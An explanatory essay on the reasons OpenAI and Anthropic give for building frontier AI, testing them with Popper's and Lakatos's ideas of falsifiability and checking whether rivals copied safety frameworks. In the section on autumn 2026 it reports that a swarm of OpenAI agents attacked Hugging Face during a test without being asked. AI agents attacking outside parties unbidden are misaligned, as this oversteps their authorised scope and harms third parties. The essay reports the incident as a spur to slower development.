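# Checkable predictions behind AI labs' reasons for building frontier AI

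## What reasons do AI labs give for building systems they call dangerous?

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees launched in 2021 and which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Each new generation of models moves the frontier, and keeping up is expensive. Vox reported that by July 2023, OpenAI had raised over $11 billion, and that Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion and wanted up to $5 billion over the following two years.

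The people who run these companies have also warned that the technology could be catastrophic. On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All three companies continued building AI after the statement. Roose (2023) wrote at the time, in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that many industry leaders were warning about a technology they were "furiously racing to build faster than their competitors".

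The public case for building frontier AI comes mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, because Altman and Amodei have explained their reasons at some length. Hassabis and Musk are easier to quote on the danger than on their own reasons for building. Hassabis signed the extinction statement, and Musk signed an earlier open letter, in March 2023, which called for a six-month pause on the largest models. Musk launched xAI the same year. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk responded favourably in September 2026 to an essay by Amodei on slowing down.

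Part of that case is that AI would do a great deal of good. Amodei expects it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The prospect of cures explains why somebody should build AI, but not why a company that fears the technology should do it. The labs have given seven further reasons for building it themselves.

### Others would build it anyway

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. They argued that the upside is tremendous, the cost of building it falls each year, the number of builders is rising fast, and it lies on the technological path the world is already following. They wrote that preventing it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and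 that even this might not work.

If they are right, a company that declines to build the technology changes who builds it and perhaps when, but someone still builds it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei makes a similar argument about authoritarian rivals. He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

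### A careful company at the front

Anthropic set out its founding argument on 8 March 2023. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) the company wrote that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier systems, and it gave four grounds:

- The most serious problems may only arise in models near human level.
- Some safety methods only work on large models. Its examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and Debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge.
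- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce compelling evidence of it.

Anthropic said in a footnote that a lab must develop models itself, rather than rent access to someone else's, to do three kinds of work: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". OpenAI had made a milder claim a few weeks before Anthropic's essay: "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models."

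Anthropic also said that the safety problem might be essentially unsolvable. In that case, its role would be to gather evidence that safety techniques fail and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. By this reasoning, a safety-minded lab at the frontier is worth having even if nobody should finish building such AI.

The careful-builder argument, which is closely tied to the research argument, is that somebody will be at the frontier, so it had better be a company that puts safety first. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it could not let caution keep the most safety-conscious researchers far behind the frontier, and that a lab also needs the institutional knowledge to put new safety research into real systems quickly. In December 2025 the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted an Anthropic text stating that if powerful AI is "coming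 regardless", it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the ground to others. A blunter remark, from autumn 2026, was "you can't do safety from second place". The AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of complaints against Anthropic, which thezvi discussed that October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The "race to the top" argument holds that a leading lab's safer practices will push its rivals to adopt them. Amodei argued this in interviews well before he wrote it out in full. In one, he spoke of the "gravitational pull" of a company that does well on safety without losing competitiveness, because regulators, job candidates and sometimes customers begin to expect the same of its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives the fullest definition and describes three channels. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once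 a lab publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight of the whole industry.

Amodei's example of a "race to the top" is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, other companies take much more interest in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He says the phrase does not mean hurrying to finish a safe system before a rival finishes an unsafe one. He also thinks the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei has since October backed the claim of a careful record with a list of costly decisions, including a four-month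 delay to the model Mythos.

Policy influence is the oldest of the seven reasons and the least worked out. The claim is that leading the market gives a company a say in law and government, which it can use for safety. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, a statement of founding principles, that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The Charter gives no mechanism, and the sentence could also mean, for example, that a lab at the cutting edge can shape AGI's impact directly by building it. But it is easy to see how building frontier AI could give a company access to government. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss AI regulation, and they had that meeting because of what their companies were building. Amodei now counts advocacy for "appropriate societal guardrails"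 as part of Anthropic's theory of change.

### Early release, in small steps

OpenAI's best-known reason is that releasing successively stronger models lets developers and society learn from each before the next, an approach called iterative deployment. The main source for it is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by Altman that OpenAI published in February 2023. The essay uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

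Altman wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes planning in a vacuum very difficult, and that a developer does better with a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". In his account, early models are weak enough that mistakes with them are tolerable, and releasing them lets the public experience the technology while the economy adapts and governments put rules in place. OpenAI wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". But if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted, for instance because releases were helping malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race, the company said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) kept the core of this argument, describing safety as a science in which developers learn from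 iterative deployment as well as from theory.

The same 2023 essay contains the overhang argument. An overhang is unused potential, chiefly computing power, that could produce a sudden jump in capability once someone uses it. The worry is that chips keep improving while developers wait, so whoever finally builds AGI can put far more computing power into it at once. Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff (the climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors) is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. They expected an early start to leave less of a "compute overhang" and a short timeline to make coordination easier. The argument does not appear in OpenAI's policy essay of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*.

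| Reason | Who states it | First clear statement | Latest restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others would build it anyway | OpenAI, Anthropic | Altman and colleagues, May 2023 | Amodei, November 2026: stopping is "infeasible and undesirable" |
| Safety research needs frontier models | Anthropic; OpenAI in a milder form | Anthropic, March 2023 | Amodei, September 2026: current models are a "gold mine of insight" |
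| A careful builder at the front | Anthropic | Anthropic, March 2023 | Remark on "second place", autumn 2026, in thezvi |
| Race to the top | Anthropic | Amodei's interviews, before 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
| Policy influence | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | Amodei, November 2026 |
| Iterative deployment | OpenAI | OpenAI, February 2023 | OpenAI, March 2025 |
| Avoiding an overhang | OpenAI | OpenAI, February 2023 | Absent from OpenAI, November 2026 |

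### How the reasons depend on one another

The labs' reasons for building powerful AI largely depend on the assumption that someone else could and would build it. Otherwise, a careful lab would have no careless one to displace, and a race to the top would have no other competitors. A company would not need to influence laws on powerful AI, because it could remove the need for them by not building it. Spare computing power would pose no danger, because an overhang is dangerous only if someone eventually uses it. Safety research on frontier models would be much less urgent, because the models it is meant to make safe would not exist. Iterative deployment would still be reasonable advice for a company that had already decided to build, but as a reason for a worried company to start, it also assumes that AGI is coming.

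Six of the seven reasons depend, wholly or in large part, on the claim that others would build the technology anyway. The main exception is the expected benefits. OpenAI relied on them in February 2023, when it wrote that the upside was so great that stopping forever was neither possible nor desirable. In June 2026 the company tied them to the distribution of power, arguing in *Built for broad benefit* that the future would be safer if many people held the capabilities of AI than if only a few companies, governments or individuals did.

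Anthropic's reasons also build on one another. Safety research needs frontier models, frontier models need billions of dollars, and investors who put up billions generally want a company with products to sell. An argument for research thus becomes an argument for a large commercial business. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off" between keeping its researchers near the frontier and not accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. Amodei described much the same problem in November 2026, saying that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

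In 2023, Anthropic treated speeding up AI as a drawback to weigh against the value of the research, whereas in OpenAI's early overhang argument, AI arriving sooner was part of the safest outcome. A reader can accept one argument without accepting the other, though people often group them together as "the labs' reasons".

### The wording in autumn 2026

These documents always included some mention of slowing down. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In 2023, Altman expected that developers would need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". In *Our principles*, its April 2026 update of the Charter, OpenAI still placed slowing down in the future, writing that there would be periods when it had to work with governments and other labs on serious problems before proceeding further.

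In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown now rather than in the future, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Two developments had persuaded him. AI systems had begun to contribute heavily to building their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He did not think he had been wrong to reject a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), and compared studying them for that purpose to doing human psychology on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, models were worth studying for alignment, and extra time had become valuable. The research argument, which in 2023 had been a reason to reach the frontier, was now also a reason to advance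 it more slowly.

Altman agreed within days but said that pacing does not mean stopping. His statement, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, also changed the emphasis of iterative deployment. In 2023 he had written mainly about what developers and the public learn after a model is released, and the labs' existing frontier safety frameworks (published policies linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards) had concentrated on releasing finished models. The Hugging Face attack had come out of a test, and Altman now wanted more attention on what happens during development. He said OpenAI was writing explicit "safety cases" (arguments that a step is safe to take) before the reinforcement learning runs it expected to raise capabilities meaningfully.

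The "others" in this argument have also changed. In May 2023, Altman and colleagues pointed to falling costs and a growing number of builders of every kind. In his 2026 essays, Amodei names authoritarian states, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. This version of the premise is narrower because it leaves room for democratic governments to slow their own companies down together, as Amodei now proposes.

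Altman and Amodei both still conclude that their companies should keep building AI. In the essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though within limits. Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He adds that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe safe AI was possible, "we would stop".

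## What would make such a reason checkable?

Amodei promises that Anthropic "would stop" if it ceased to believe safe AI was possible, but he gives no measure or date for checking this. In the same essay he writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy", but he doesn't say what record would have counted against the strategy. Both statements may be sincere and correct, but an outsider can't tell what would be different if they were wrong.

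Philosophers of science faced this problem long ago in physics, psychology and the theory of history. Each of the labs' reasons contains factual claims about what rivals, governments, researchers or the public will do. Although a company's reason for building something is not quite a scientific theory, one can test these claims like any others.

### Claims that rule something out

In 1919 the young Karl Popper noticed a difference between Einstein's physics and the psychology then fashionable in Vienna. Einstein's theory, Popper (1957) recalled in *Science*, implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place in photographs of an eclipse. If they had not, the theory would have been wrong. The psychologist Alfred Adler explained behaviour through feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown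 it, and another who gives his life trying to save a child. Adler's theory could explain both men, since the first needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper decided that this ability to explain any behaviour, which Adler's admirers thought was the theory's great strength, was a weakness because nothing anyone did could count against the theory.

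A lab can say that it is helping society to learn when it releases a model early, and that it is being careful when it holds one back. Either explanation may be true, but if "we are the responsible company" fits both decisions, then neither decision is evidence for it.

Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who didn't hold the theory would have expected to fail. He also insisted, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that the criteria of refutation have to be "laid down beforehand".

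Popper had universal laws in mind, which a single genuine exception refutes. The labs' reasons allow exceptions. Amodei says that other companies take more interest in a practice "almost without fail" once job candidates mention it, and one indifferent company would not prove him wrong. Even for physics, Popper accepted that one conflicting observation is never enough in practice, since the observer may have made a mistake. For the labs' reasons, it makes more sense to ask how much more likely an outcome would be if the reason were true than if it were false.

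### Who takes the blame when a prediction fails

Philosophers name the second difficulty after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis makes predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, the extra premises about instruments, surroundings and background facts that connect it to something observable. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

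The race-to-the-top argument predicts that rivals will copy a safer practice only if several such assumptions hold. Rivals have to know about the practice and be able to afford it. Recruits or customers have to care about it. The company that started it has to be strong enough that rivals worry about losing those people to it. If rivals don't copy the practice, a supporter can say that one of these assumptions failed and keep the main idea.

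It is sometimes right to keep a theory after its prediction fails and give up another assumption instead. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun. But Vulcan did not exist, and explaining the orbit required Einstein's theory of gravitation.

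Logic alone could not have distinguished the good rescue from the bad one, but both predicted a planet in a particular place, and astronomers could look for it. An excuse for a lab's failed prediction should also make a new prediction that can be checked. Amodei's remark that the race to the top works less powerfully for a company that isn't in the lead is a reasonable auxiliary assumption. If it is right, rivals should copy Anthropic more when it is ahead than when it is behind. Because he wrote this in November 2026, events in 2027 would be a fair test of it, but it is a weaker excuse for what happened in 2024.

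Imre Lakatos, a philosopher whom Popper taught, built this into a general account in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973). He argued that scientists have "thick skins" and don't drop a theory merely because some facts contradict it. He thought we should judge a whole research programme, which has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. A progressive programme predicts new facts, and some of them turn out to be true. Edmond Halley, working with Newton's theory, correctly predicted the return of a comet 72 years ahead. In a degenerating programme, supporters change the belt only to accommodate what has already happened. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. It came in Russia instead, and Marxists explained the failed prediction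 afterwards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a prediction earns credit for novelty only if neither a rival programme nor conventional wisdom already made it.

In Lakatos's terms, the hard core for a lab such as Anthropic is roughly that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier. The protective belt around that claim has changed, since Amodei now says that extra time would have taught little in 2023 but is valuable in 2026. Whether readers see this as learning or as a new argument for the old position will depend on how sympathetic they are to the company. Lakatos's test is whether the revised view predicts anything that the old one did not. If extra time is now valuable, a lab that slows down should be able to point after a year to alignment results that the extra months produced. If the revision only explains why a pause was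 wrong in 2023, it fails the test, because it accommodates bad news without making a new prediction.

Lakatos thought a research programme might need decades to get going, and that sticking with a degenerating one was not dishonest so long as its record stayed public. Such patience is much riskier with frontier AI than with comets, because the AI companies themselves say that a wrong bet could be catastrophic. That is a good reason to insist that their predictions include dates.

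### Four requirements

A usable prediction from one of the labs' reasons therefore needs four things:

- A named measure, so that two people who disagree about the lab can agree about what happened.
- A date by which it should happen. Without one, a failure is always a success that hasn't arrived yet.
- A result that would count against the reason, stated before anyone knows the outcome.
- A rival explanation that predicts something else. If every plausible story predicts the same outcome, the outcome can't help anyone choose between them.

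"Anthropic's example makes other companies take safety more seriously" meets none of these. An invented version that meets all four would be: "Within a year of Anthropic adopting a rule that can delay its own launches, at least two of its three largest rivals will adopt a similar rule that no law requires, and will keep to it the first time it delays a launch. If fewer than two do so, that counts against the race to the top." The rival explanation is that companies adopt such rules when the law demands them or when they require no sacrifice. People could dispute the numbers, but they could all tell whether the prediction had come true.

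The blogger Scott Alexander asked OpenAI for something similar in 2023. His Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* discusses the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. OpenAI gave the typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander called this a great start, but asked who decides whether the chance is better than even, what AGI means, and which projects share OpenAI's values. He wanted firmer plans, with triggers and responses, so that nobody could change the criteria later. The Charter's trigger has something like a measure and a time span, which is more than most of the labs' statements have, but the Charter doesn't say who judges whether the trigger has been met.

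### Commercial interest as the standing rival

Profit is a rival explanation for nearly everything the labs do. They might have acted the same way without any worry about safety. Alexander raised the possibility that OpenAI is "a normal corporation" that wants to make money and publishes nice-sounding statements to defuse criticism. He didn't like this conclusion, and pointed out that OpenAI had talked about safety since its founding in 2015. He also relayed a more cynical idea from Brian Chau, that the warnings are a form of advertising, because a company that says its product might take over the world is also telling customers that the product is powerful.

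Commercial interest is a strong rival explanation because it predicts much of the record, including the fundraising, the products and the speed. But people can easily stretch it to fit opposite behaviors, as Adler's followers did with inferiority. When Amodei called for slower development, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* asked "Cui bono?" (who benefits?) and answered that regulation would burden newcomers and protect incumbents such as Anthropic. That may well be right, but if moving fast and asking everyone to slow down both show greed, neither can count against the cynic's explanation, and the lab's explanation has the same problem. thezvi reports Amodei's related point that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the costly decisions he listed.

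The commercial explanation must also rule something out. A fair version is that a company acting on commercial interest won't give up revenue, its lead over competitors or political standing unless it can expect to gain at least as much through reputation, recruitment or legal protection. Sacrifices are therefore better evidence than statements, but they are still hard to interpret because outsiders rarely know what a company expected in return. For several of Anthropic's decisions, thezvi favours a third explanation. He accepts that the sacrifices were substantial and doubts that the company was scheming, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the decisions, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. A decision that a company had to take is weak evidence about its motives either way.

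The race to the top needs to be tested against a different rival explanation, that other labs would have adopted the same practices without Anthropic. Commercial motives among the followers don't count against the theory, because Amodei says it works by "using market-like forces". If OpenAI copies a practice of Anthropic's purely to avoid losing recruits, the theory has succeeded. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* raises the rival explanation for safety frameworks, which may be similar across labs because they all face the same regulatory pressure. The two explanations predict different timing and places of adoption. If Anthropic is the cause, rivals should follow soon after it moves, including where no law requires them to.

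### A worked example with invented numbers

A likelihood ratio puts a number on how well an observation separates two explanations. It is the probability of the observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a belief, write it as odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the race to the top works. All the probabilities in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

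| Observation | Probability if the race to the top works | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio if seen | Belief if seen | Belief if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals publish a safety framework | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 57% | 33% |
| Rivals keep a costly rule | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 80% | 32% |

Publishing a framework costs little, and a company has several reasons to do it, so it is fairly likely in either case. Seeing a company publish one moves the odds from even to 1.33 to 1, or 57%. A company is much less likely to keep a rule that costs it money unless something is pushing it to do so, so seeing that moves the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%.

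The last column shows that belief would have dropped to 33% if rivals had published no frameworks at all, almost as far as it drops when they fail to keep a costly rule. The framework test was therefore worth running, even though passing it can't provide much support for the race to the top.

Passing several easy tests is also not equivalent to passing a hard one. If three rivals independently decide to publish frameworks, the ratio of 1.33 applies three times and belief reaches 70%. But if all three publish because of the same new law, they count as roughly one observation, and belief stays near 57%. The shared regulatory pressure that worries Dubach would have this effect.

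An excuse that weakens the evidence from a failed prediction also weakens the evidence from a successful one. Suppose rivals drop the costly rule, and a supporter replies that they were never likely to keep it because Anthropic wasn't far enough ahead. The supporter is then saying that the probability of rivals keeping the rule was only 0.2, not 0.6, even if the race to the top works. With that lower probability, belief falls only to 48% instead of 32%, but it would have risen to just 57% instead of 80% if rivals had kept the rule. The supporter has to use the same probability for both outcomes, and stating it in advance makes it hard to change afterwards.

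Much of the argument about the labs' motives is about the 0.15, the probability of seeing the same conduct if the flattering explanation is false. A critic who thinks rivals would have kept the rule anyway with probability 0.4 gets a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and ends at 60%, while the same evidence takes someone who uses 0.15 to 80%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they disagree about what companies do when nobody is pushing them to raise their standards, which they could study.

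### Three kinds of claim

Each of the labs' reasons mixes claims that differ in how directly anyone can check them. Anyone can check some of them now against the public record. Others need a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. The rest are counterfactual claims about what would have happened if a company had acted differently.

| Reason | Checkable now | Checkable through a proxy | Counterfactual |
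|---|---|---|---|
| Others would build it anyway | How quickly rivals catch up with a leader | How much of their progress comes from copying it | Whether they would have got there without it |
| Race to the top | Whether and when rivals adopt a practice | Whether the practice makes their models safer, judged by tests | Whether they would have adopted it anyway |
| A careful builder at the front | Whether the lab keeps its rules when they cost it something | How careful it is, judged by its incidents | Whether another lab in its place would have done worse |
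| Safety research needs frontier models | Which published results used a frontier model | How far those results reduce risk, judged by tests | What outside researchers would have found with the same money |
| Policy influence | Which laws the lab backed and which passed | Its share in the outcome, judged by drafts and officials' accounts | What the law would have been without it |
| Iterative deployment | Whether a release led to a fix or a rule before the next one | How well society adapted, judged by surveys and incidents | Whether one late, large release would have gone worse |
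| Avoiding an overhang | How fast computing power and capabilities have grown | How much unused potential remains, judged by spending and efficiency | Whether waiting would have ended in a bigger jump |

Using a proxy adds the assumption that it tracks what it is meant to measure. For example, a lab with few reported incidents may be careful, or it may be bad at noticing them.

The labs' boldest claims are in the last column. Amodei's is that Anthropic's existence could make the total risk from AI lower than it would otherwise be. We can't observe a world without Anthropic for comparison, but evidence can still rule out some possibilities. In a textbook puzzle from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. An observer can't tell how many of each they bought, but can rule out six oranges. Similarly, a record of rivals ignoring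 every practice Anthropic introduced would rule out the claim that its example made them safer, though even a record of rivals copying everything wouldn't show whether they would have done so anyway.

### Motives, and conditions written in advance

A claim that nobody can test may still be true. Popper wanted to separate science from pseudo-science, but he knew that pseudo-science "may happen to stumble on the truth", and he didn't doubt that much of what Freud and Adler had written was important. Anthropic may have lowered the risk from AI even if no observation could ever establish it. But then its supporters can't cite events as evidence that it did, and have to argue from the plausibility of their premises.

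Showing that the labs' reasons suit the people who give them also doesn't refute those reasons. The founders of a frontier lab have a great deal of money and influence at stake, and people with a stake in a conclusion tend to find arguments for it. But Lakatos held that a theory's value depends on its support in the facts, not on the people who believe it. If a chief executive would say "it is better that we build it" with probability 0.95 whether or not it was true, hearing it is no evidence either way, and a belief of 50% should stay at 50%.

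Motive matters more later, when someone has to decide whether the evidence has turned against the reason. That person usually benefits if it hasn't. Writing down what would count against the reason, before anyone knows how the evidence will turn out, limits how far that person can change the standard.

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI working on how to control AI systems smarter than their makers. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he wanted rules that would help someone tell whether racing to build a dangerous technology really is the best path or "a hubristic self-delusion". He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for everyone else because it helps the company win and the company thinks its winning is better for the world. By this definition, a lab can be racing even if it thinks its own speed has no effect on anyone else's.

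His example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists joined to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first. That was a good reason, but it rested on a factual premise that at some point stopped being true. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once this was clear. The project went on, and the United States used the bomb on Japan.

Saunders draws several principles for racers from this. They should write down the conditions under which they would stop, such as having a lead so large that they no longer need to hurry, or a change in themselves or their rivals that makes their own victory less desirable. They should keep checking how close the race is, because a rival just behind may have got there by copying the leader and be unable to overtake. Saunders describes this as racing "your own shadow". For a race with China, he wants people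 to track the actual construction of data centres rather than rely on rough estimates of how fast China could build. Racers should also weigh how bad it would be for the rival to win, and make a serious attempt at alternatives such as negotiation, which can't succeed if nobody tries them. People without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision, because Saunders thinks that even those who have worked hard to make a system safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers.

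He judged that OpenAI had made no serious attempt to follow the principles about racing, though he later gave it partial credit for trying one alternative without success. He also mentioned the Charter's promise to assist a rival, but thought it mostly unrealistic. This is only one account, from a former employee who left distrusting the leadership, but his principles don't depend on its accuracy.

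Saunders's exit conditions, though, only partly meet the four requirements. He doesn't say how big a lead is big enough, or who would measure it. But he does offer a realistic idea of stopping, in which a lab that met its exit conditions could stop trying to make its models more intelligent and work instead on products and on making existing models more reliable. He doesn't expect a lab to close, and doesn't think closing would help. A company that stopped in this way could still have something to sell, so it would find the promise easier to keep and have weaker excuses for breaking it.

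## Have rivals copied the safety practices of the leading lab?

The race to the top is easier to check than most of the labs' reasons because it is a claim about what other companies do, and companies publish much of what they do about safety. The two best-documented practices are frontier safety frameworks and access for outside evaluators, which both have dates and written terms to compare. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and in September 2026 it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

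### What the theory predicts

Amodei's argument implies a mechanism with roughly these steps:

1. A leading lab adopts a safety practice that outsiders can see, and continues to do well commercially.
2. Job candidates, customers, regulators and journalists notice, and ask other labs why they don't do the same.
3. The other labs conclude that they can afford the practice, since a competitor manages it, and that refusing will lose them recruits, contracts or goodwill.
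4. They adopt it. The first lab no longer stands out, so it looks for another practice.

If competition for staff and customers pushes rivals to copy a lab's safety practice, they should adopt it within months, because companies recruit and sell all year round. They should also keep its burdensome terms, since a weaker version wouldn't satisfy anyone paying attention. They should move sooner when the lab that started the practice leads the market.

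The last prediction is Amodei's own. In October 2026, he answered Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic in a reply that thezvi published. He wrote that the forces behind such copying become "hugely more effective" when the company setting the example is at the frontier, and that he had learned this lesson repeatedly. If so, the effect should be visible in past events, and we can check for it there as well as in 2027.

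If other labs would have adopted the same practices without Anthropic, because of government pressure, ideas from elsewhere or their own accidents, adoptions should instead cluster around summits, legal deadlines and scandals.

### Safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy requires stronger security and stricter limits on use for a model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

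Four days later, governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

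| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic | Government pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 (beta) | 3 | Britain had asked labs for their safety policies that autumn |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | The Seoul summit opened four days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | The Seoul deadline was a week away |
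| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 | The draft appeared at the Seoul deadline, and the final version weeks after new EU duties began |

Four more companies signed the commitments later, bringing the total to 20. The later web edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that published a framework. The start-up Magic and the Korean company Naver published theirs in the summer of 2024. Most of the others, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, published theirs in roughly the first ten days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit.

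Some signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, still listed six signatories with no framework in December 2025, including Mistral, Zhipu AI and Minimax. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

A deadline explains the February 2025 cluster much better than recruitment does. If job candidates and customers had been pressing Meta since September 2023, it would be odd for that pressure to work in the week before a promise to governments was due.

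OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind eight months after. These two cases are better evidence for Amodei because no rule with a deadline yet required a framework. The two companies also competed most directly with Anthropic for researchers, so his mechanism should be strongest for them. But the British government had asked the leading labs to publish safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The idea also did not come from Anthropic. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) credits METR itself with introducing it in 2023, so OpenAI could have taken it from METR as easily as from a competitor.

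A supporter can answer that governments asked for frameworks at Seoul partly because three labs had shown that a company could write one and stay in business. Amodei's account includes influence through regulators, so on this reading Anthropic deserves some of the credit even for Meta's framework. This reply is plausible and fits the order of events, but it makes the theory harder to test. Every later law that requires a framework would count as a success for the race to the top, whether or not competition between companies helped bring it about.

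Such laws soon followed. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must write and apply a safety framework if they sign the code's safety chapter. Mistral signed the code, but METR's index still had no Mistral framework in December 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework.

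After mid-2025, the existence of a framework is weak evidence about the effect of competition. The clearest evidence comes from the eight months before the Seoul summit, when two rivals followed the leading lab and most did not.

### What rivals copied and what they left out

The frameworks of the first three labs have much in common. Each lists the kinds of catastrophe it covers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Each also sets capability thresholds, specifies when the company will test for them, and links them to security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to limits on deployment. These similarities make it unlikely that the companies wrote the documents in isolation.

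The labs differ more on when to stop. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The beta version of OpenAI's policy similarly barred the company from developing a model further if it still rated the risk "critical" after applying safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols if appropriate, which allowed it to continue without pausing. OpenAI therefore passes the test of keeping the costly commitment to stop, at least on paper, and Google DeepMind passes it only in part.

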